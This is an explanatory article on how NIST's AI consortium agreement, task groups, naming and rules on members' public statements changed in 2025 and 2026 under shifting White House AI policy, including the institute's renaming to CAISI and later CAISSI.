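NIST may have promised only that the work would be open to organizations that took part, not that everyone else could watch. The promise appears on its FAQ page in the same sentence as an offer of "a hub for interested parties to work together". Even in this narrower sense, NIST kept the promise only for those who applied early, because it stopped taking letters of interest on January 15, 2024, and did not invite new ones until May 29, 2026.

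## How NIST changed the agreement in 2025 and 2026

### The revision of March 2025

President Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The repeal did not end the members' agreements, because NIST's power to sign them comes from the U.S. Code. But many of the consortium's tasks came from Biden's order, so NIST's research plan no longer matched the president's policy.

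In early March 2025, NIST sent members a revised agreement. The technology magazine WIRED reported that NIST had cut "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted members to bring. NIST had also dropped work on tracing the origins of digital content and labeling AI-made material, which was most of the Synthetic Content group's task. It now asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias".

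Researchers who had worked with the US AI Safety Institute objected anonymously in the same article. One feared that algorithms would discriminate against people, for example because of their income, and that nobody would check. Another asked what it meant for humans to flourish, because the revised agreement gave "human flourishing" as one reason for reducing ideological bias. The phrase came from politics, where the 2024 Republican Party platform had promised AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing", as The National noted. Trump also used the phrase in his January 2025 executive order on AI.

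The administration explained its position more fully in July 2025, when Trump signed an order about the AI that federal agencies buy. Michigan Public (2025) reported that companies selling to the government would have to strip their models of "ideological agendas". The order included diversity, equity and inclusion and critical race theory among these, and described such ideas as "an existential threat to reliable AI". The argument seems to be that training a model to favor certain political ideas makes its answers less accurate.

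Trump also said the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality", although NIST had removed "AI fairness" from its list in March. He used "fairness" in a different sense from the researchers. Trump was worried about chatbots that take a political side, whereas a fairness researcher might check whether a bank's model wrongly rejects more applicants from one group than from another. NIST could have asked members to study both problems.

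In April, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners. The demand was awkward for NIST, which had long protected its reputation for staying out of politics.

Neither NIST nor any member seems to have said publicly whether members signed the revised agreement. In March 2026, NIST still counted more than 290 organizations under the consortium agreement, about as many as in December 2024. A member that refuses to sign an amendment loses its agreement, so unless the figure was out of date, either nearly everyone signed or NIST did not enforce the revision. Some evidence suggests that NIST stopped pursuing the revision. On an FAQ page updated in June 2025, NIST still described the consortium's subject as "trustworthy and responsible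 AI", and it did not mention an earlier amendment in its public statements about the 2026 one.

### The institute's new name and the AI Action Plan

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Broadband Breakfast, he said it would promote American innovation in commercial AI while ensuring that the systems "remain secure to our national security standards". By March 2026, according to NIST, CAISI's work included helping American AI spread at home and abroad, tracking competition with China, and protecting US systems from adversaries. CAISI also tested models for dangerous abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, so some of the institute's safety work continued as national security work.

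The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, with more than 90 recommendations for federal agencies. More than 25 of them name NIST. One was for the agency to convene the "NIST AI Consortium", a name the group officially received ten months later. Its members were to help establish a new science of measurement "to promote the development of AI".

The plan also required NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. This affected the consortium too, because NIST had said members' work would help put the framework into practice. In March 2026, NIST listed the revised framework and a "re-envisioned" consortium among its upcoming work.

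### The six task groups

On May 29, 2026, NIST (2026) announced the consortium's new name and scope in the Federal Register. It cited the AI Action Plan, Trump's January 2025 order and a 2020 law on AI research as its authority. In its press release, NIST named six task groups and added that the consortium would promote the use of American AI and invest in science that uses AI.

| Task group | Task | Link to earlier work |
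|---|---|---|
| AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Draft | Draft standards for checking whether a system meets its design requirements and suits its purpose | NIST had already published an outline |
| AI Documentation Cards | Write templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests | NIST had already published an outline on datasets and models |
| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | Build a tool kit for assessing AI's risks and impacts | Supports ARIA, an existing NIST program |
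| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | Identify and rank the gaps and open questions in the science of testing AI | Overlaps with the old Capability Evaluations group |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Look for ways to reduce misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack | Joint work with IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies |
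| Chemical and Biological Security | Share new approaches to measuring and evaluating AI in these fields | Restarted from AISIC |

NIST used the word "restarting" only for the chemical and biological group. In May it said the consortium would continue "some" of the rest of the old work, and in July it said "much" of it would continue.

A "zero draft" is an early but thorough draft of a standard, which NIST gives to private standards bodies to finish. The group writing one therefore has a clearer route to influence than AISIC's working groups had. If a standards body adopts the text, buyers may ask for products that meet it, even from companies that never joined the consortium.

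NIST did not abandon every subject the administration disliked. Members of the BENGAL group are to study misinformation, which the AI Action Plan recommended removing from the Risk Management Framework, and the group's name includes the word "bias". But BENGAL is meant to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence, and NIST did not mention discrimination against members of the public when it described the group.

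None of the six groups is devoted to synthetic content, but NIST may return to the subject. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), an automated summary of the May notice, lists authenticating digital content among the consortium's possible focus areas, along with health care, agriculture, energy and the monitoring of AI systems after their release. The summary also mentions separate groups for national security research. NIST alone would decide who could join them and would set the security rules later.

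### How the amendment binds existing members

NIST wrote in the Federal Register notice that existing members "may be asked" to sign amendments to their agreements, but said in the press release the same day that they "must sign".

Both descriptions can be true, because "may be asked" left NIST free to decide whether to send an amendment. NIST had sent out the drafts by late July 2026. Article 6.1 of the original agreement then applied, so a member that did not sign would lose its place. The press release therefore describes members' position more accurately.

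NIST required a signature from someone with the legal power to bind the member organization, so a member that ignored the draft would not have accepted the new terms. NIST does not seem to have published a deadline, so a member that delayed signing may have kept its old agreement for some time.

The choice would have been hardest for a group such as the National Fair Housing Alliance, which could have joined to work on fairness. If it signed, it could still have studied discrimination elsewhere, but NIST was no longer asking for that expertise in the consortium.

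NIST also asked each member to name everyone who takes part, including informal and short-term helpers. Newcomers cannot take part until NIST returns a signed amendment naming them. So NIST should have a good record of who is working for each member, but it has not offered to publish one.

The new contract is less public than the old one. NIST posted the 2023 template on its website, but now says it will give the new one to "qualifying applicants". It does not seem to have published the amendment either, so the public has to infer the changes from NIST's web pages.

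### What changed in the wording

NIST reused many of its old sentences in 2026, which makes the changes easy to find.

| Subject | Original wording | Wording in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the consortium will measure | "trustworthy and responsible AI" | "super intelligence" |
| How it will work | "open and transparent" | No equivalent phrase |
| Expertise wanted from members | 17 areas | 11 areas |
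| Space that members may offer | For researchers, workshops and conferences | For workshops and conferences |
| What members say they are promoting | "trustworthy" AI and its "responsible use" | "innovative and secure" development and use of AI |

Seven areas of expertise are missing from the list that NIST posted in October 2026: safety, fairness, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, red-teaming, socio-technical methods, and how humans and AI work together. In March 2025, WIRED had reported the removal of only safety, fairness and responsible AI. NIST may have removed the other four then or later.

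The only new area is security vulnerabilities. It covers part of what red-teamers do, such as tricking an AI agent into sending private files to a stranger. Red-teamers may also try to make a chatbot give dangerous medical advice, which is a serious fault but not usually a security vulnerability. NIST kept ten areas, including governance, explainability and workforce skills, so a trade union could still contribute, though a civil rights group would find it harder to do so.

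The notices also show the change of emphasis. NIST wrote in the Federal Register (2023) that much of the research would focus on "safer, more trustworthy AI systems". In the summary of the 2026 notice, it wrote about the challenges of developing and deploying "AI-based innovations". But NIST did not include "reducing ideological bias" in the October list or in its descriptions of the task groups. The phrase may still be in the unpublished amendment.

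On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their letters, websites and reports. The order gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House's reason for the change was that "artificial intelligence" suggests the tools only copy human thinking. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but the new term does not mean that NIST recruited universities and banks to help build one.

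NIST seems to have replaced the words almost mechanically. It last changed its general page on AI, now called *Super intelligence* (2017), on September 30, the day after the order. By October 20 the consortium's invitation listed "Super Intelligence Metrology" as an area of expertise, where the 2023 list had included AI metrology. The order exempts existing contracts, so it did not require NIST to change agreements that members had already signed.

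### What members may say in public

The 2023 agreement included a short statement about the consortium that members could use without asking NIST. In its July 2026 FAQ, NIST told members that the amended agreement limits their public statements about the consortium to a new version of that statement. It said that they should make no "further public statements" and that it will take "appropriate action" if they do. NIST did not specify the action, but it can end any member's agreement on 30 days' notice.

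Members may share social media posts about the consortium only if the posts originally came from NIST. To publish something longer, such as an op-ed, they must send NIST the draft for review by its public affairs office. The FAQ does not make this clear, but the review rule presumably covers only articles about the consortium, because it would be strange for Apple or Princeton to need permission for everything they publish.

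There is a reasonable case for some control, because a company could use its membership to suggest that NIST had approved its products or certified them as safe. The permitted statement, which is the same for every member, prevents this by saying that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse them.

NIST's new rule goes much further than was needed to prevent that, since a ban on claiming NIST's endorsement would have been enough. The rule would require NIST's clearance for NVIDIA's 2024 announcement, which named the tools it planned to bring, and for a university's report that two of its researchers had spent a year in the Documentation Cards group. On a literal reading, a member would also need NIST's permission to object publicly to the removal of fairness from the consortium's work. Members' own accounts were already one of the few ways to find out what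 they had contributed, and the new rule makes such accounts less likely.

### Did the work resume?

NIST described the consortium's research as "ongoing" in its May 2026 notice. Two months later, it said it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests that they had slowed or stopped.

An August start would have been difficult. On July 30, NIST was still telling members how to correct errors in their draft amendments, such as a misspelled name or the wrong lead researcher. It also planned to finish this round of amendments before adding new people to members' teams, so an organization whose staff had changed since 2024 might have had nobody allowed to attend.

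NIST does not seem to have announced any meeting, result or new member of the renamed consortium since then. There may still have been some, because NIST planned to tell applicants its decisions directly and says that it will give the full list of activities, "with its goals and outcomes", to members. A task group could therefore be active without any public record until it published a draft.

The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience is the only name under the letter A on NIST's later list of members that was not on the inaugural list. It may have joined in 2024, when the consortium was still growing, so its presence is weak evidence of recruitment in 2026. No member seems to have announced that it was leaving.

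### Who runs the consortium now

By November 2026 the institute that once housed the consortium had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent head. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. The center has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

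In August, Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worried that officials might change or suppress findings that the technology industry disliked. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

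These problems would matter more for the consortium if CAISI still ran it. NIST has not said clearly who runs it now. Its March 2026 slides list the consortium agreement among CAISI's partnerships, but most of the other evidence suggests that a different part of NIST runs it. The consortium's manager works in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, according to the NIST page *Kamie Roberts*, although that page still uses the consortium's old name. The same laboratory runs ARIA, the program that one of the new task groups supports. The contact person on the October invitation works in NIST's "AI Research, Measurement, and Standards" unit. NIST did not mention CAISI in its May press release or its July FAQ.

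The most likely explanation is that staff elsewhere in NIST manage the consortium, while CAISSI can draw on the consortium's members for help. If so, CAISSI's silence about its own research does not mean the consortium will stop publishing too. But the head of NIST is also CAISSI's acting director, and the consortium agreement gives NIST the final say over members' joint research, so the same person is ultimately in charge of both CAISSI and that research.
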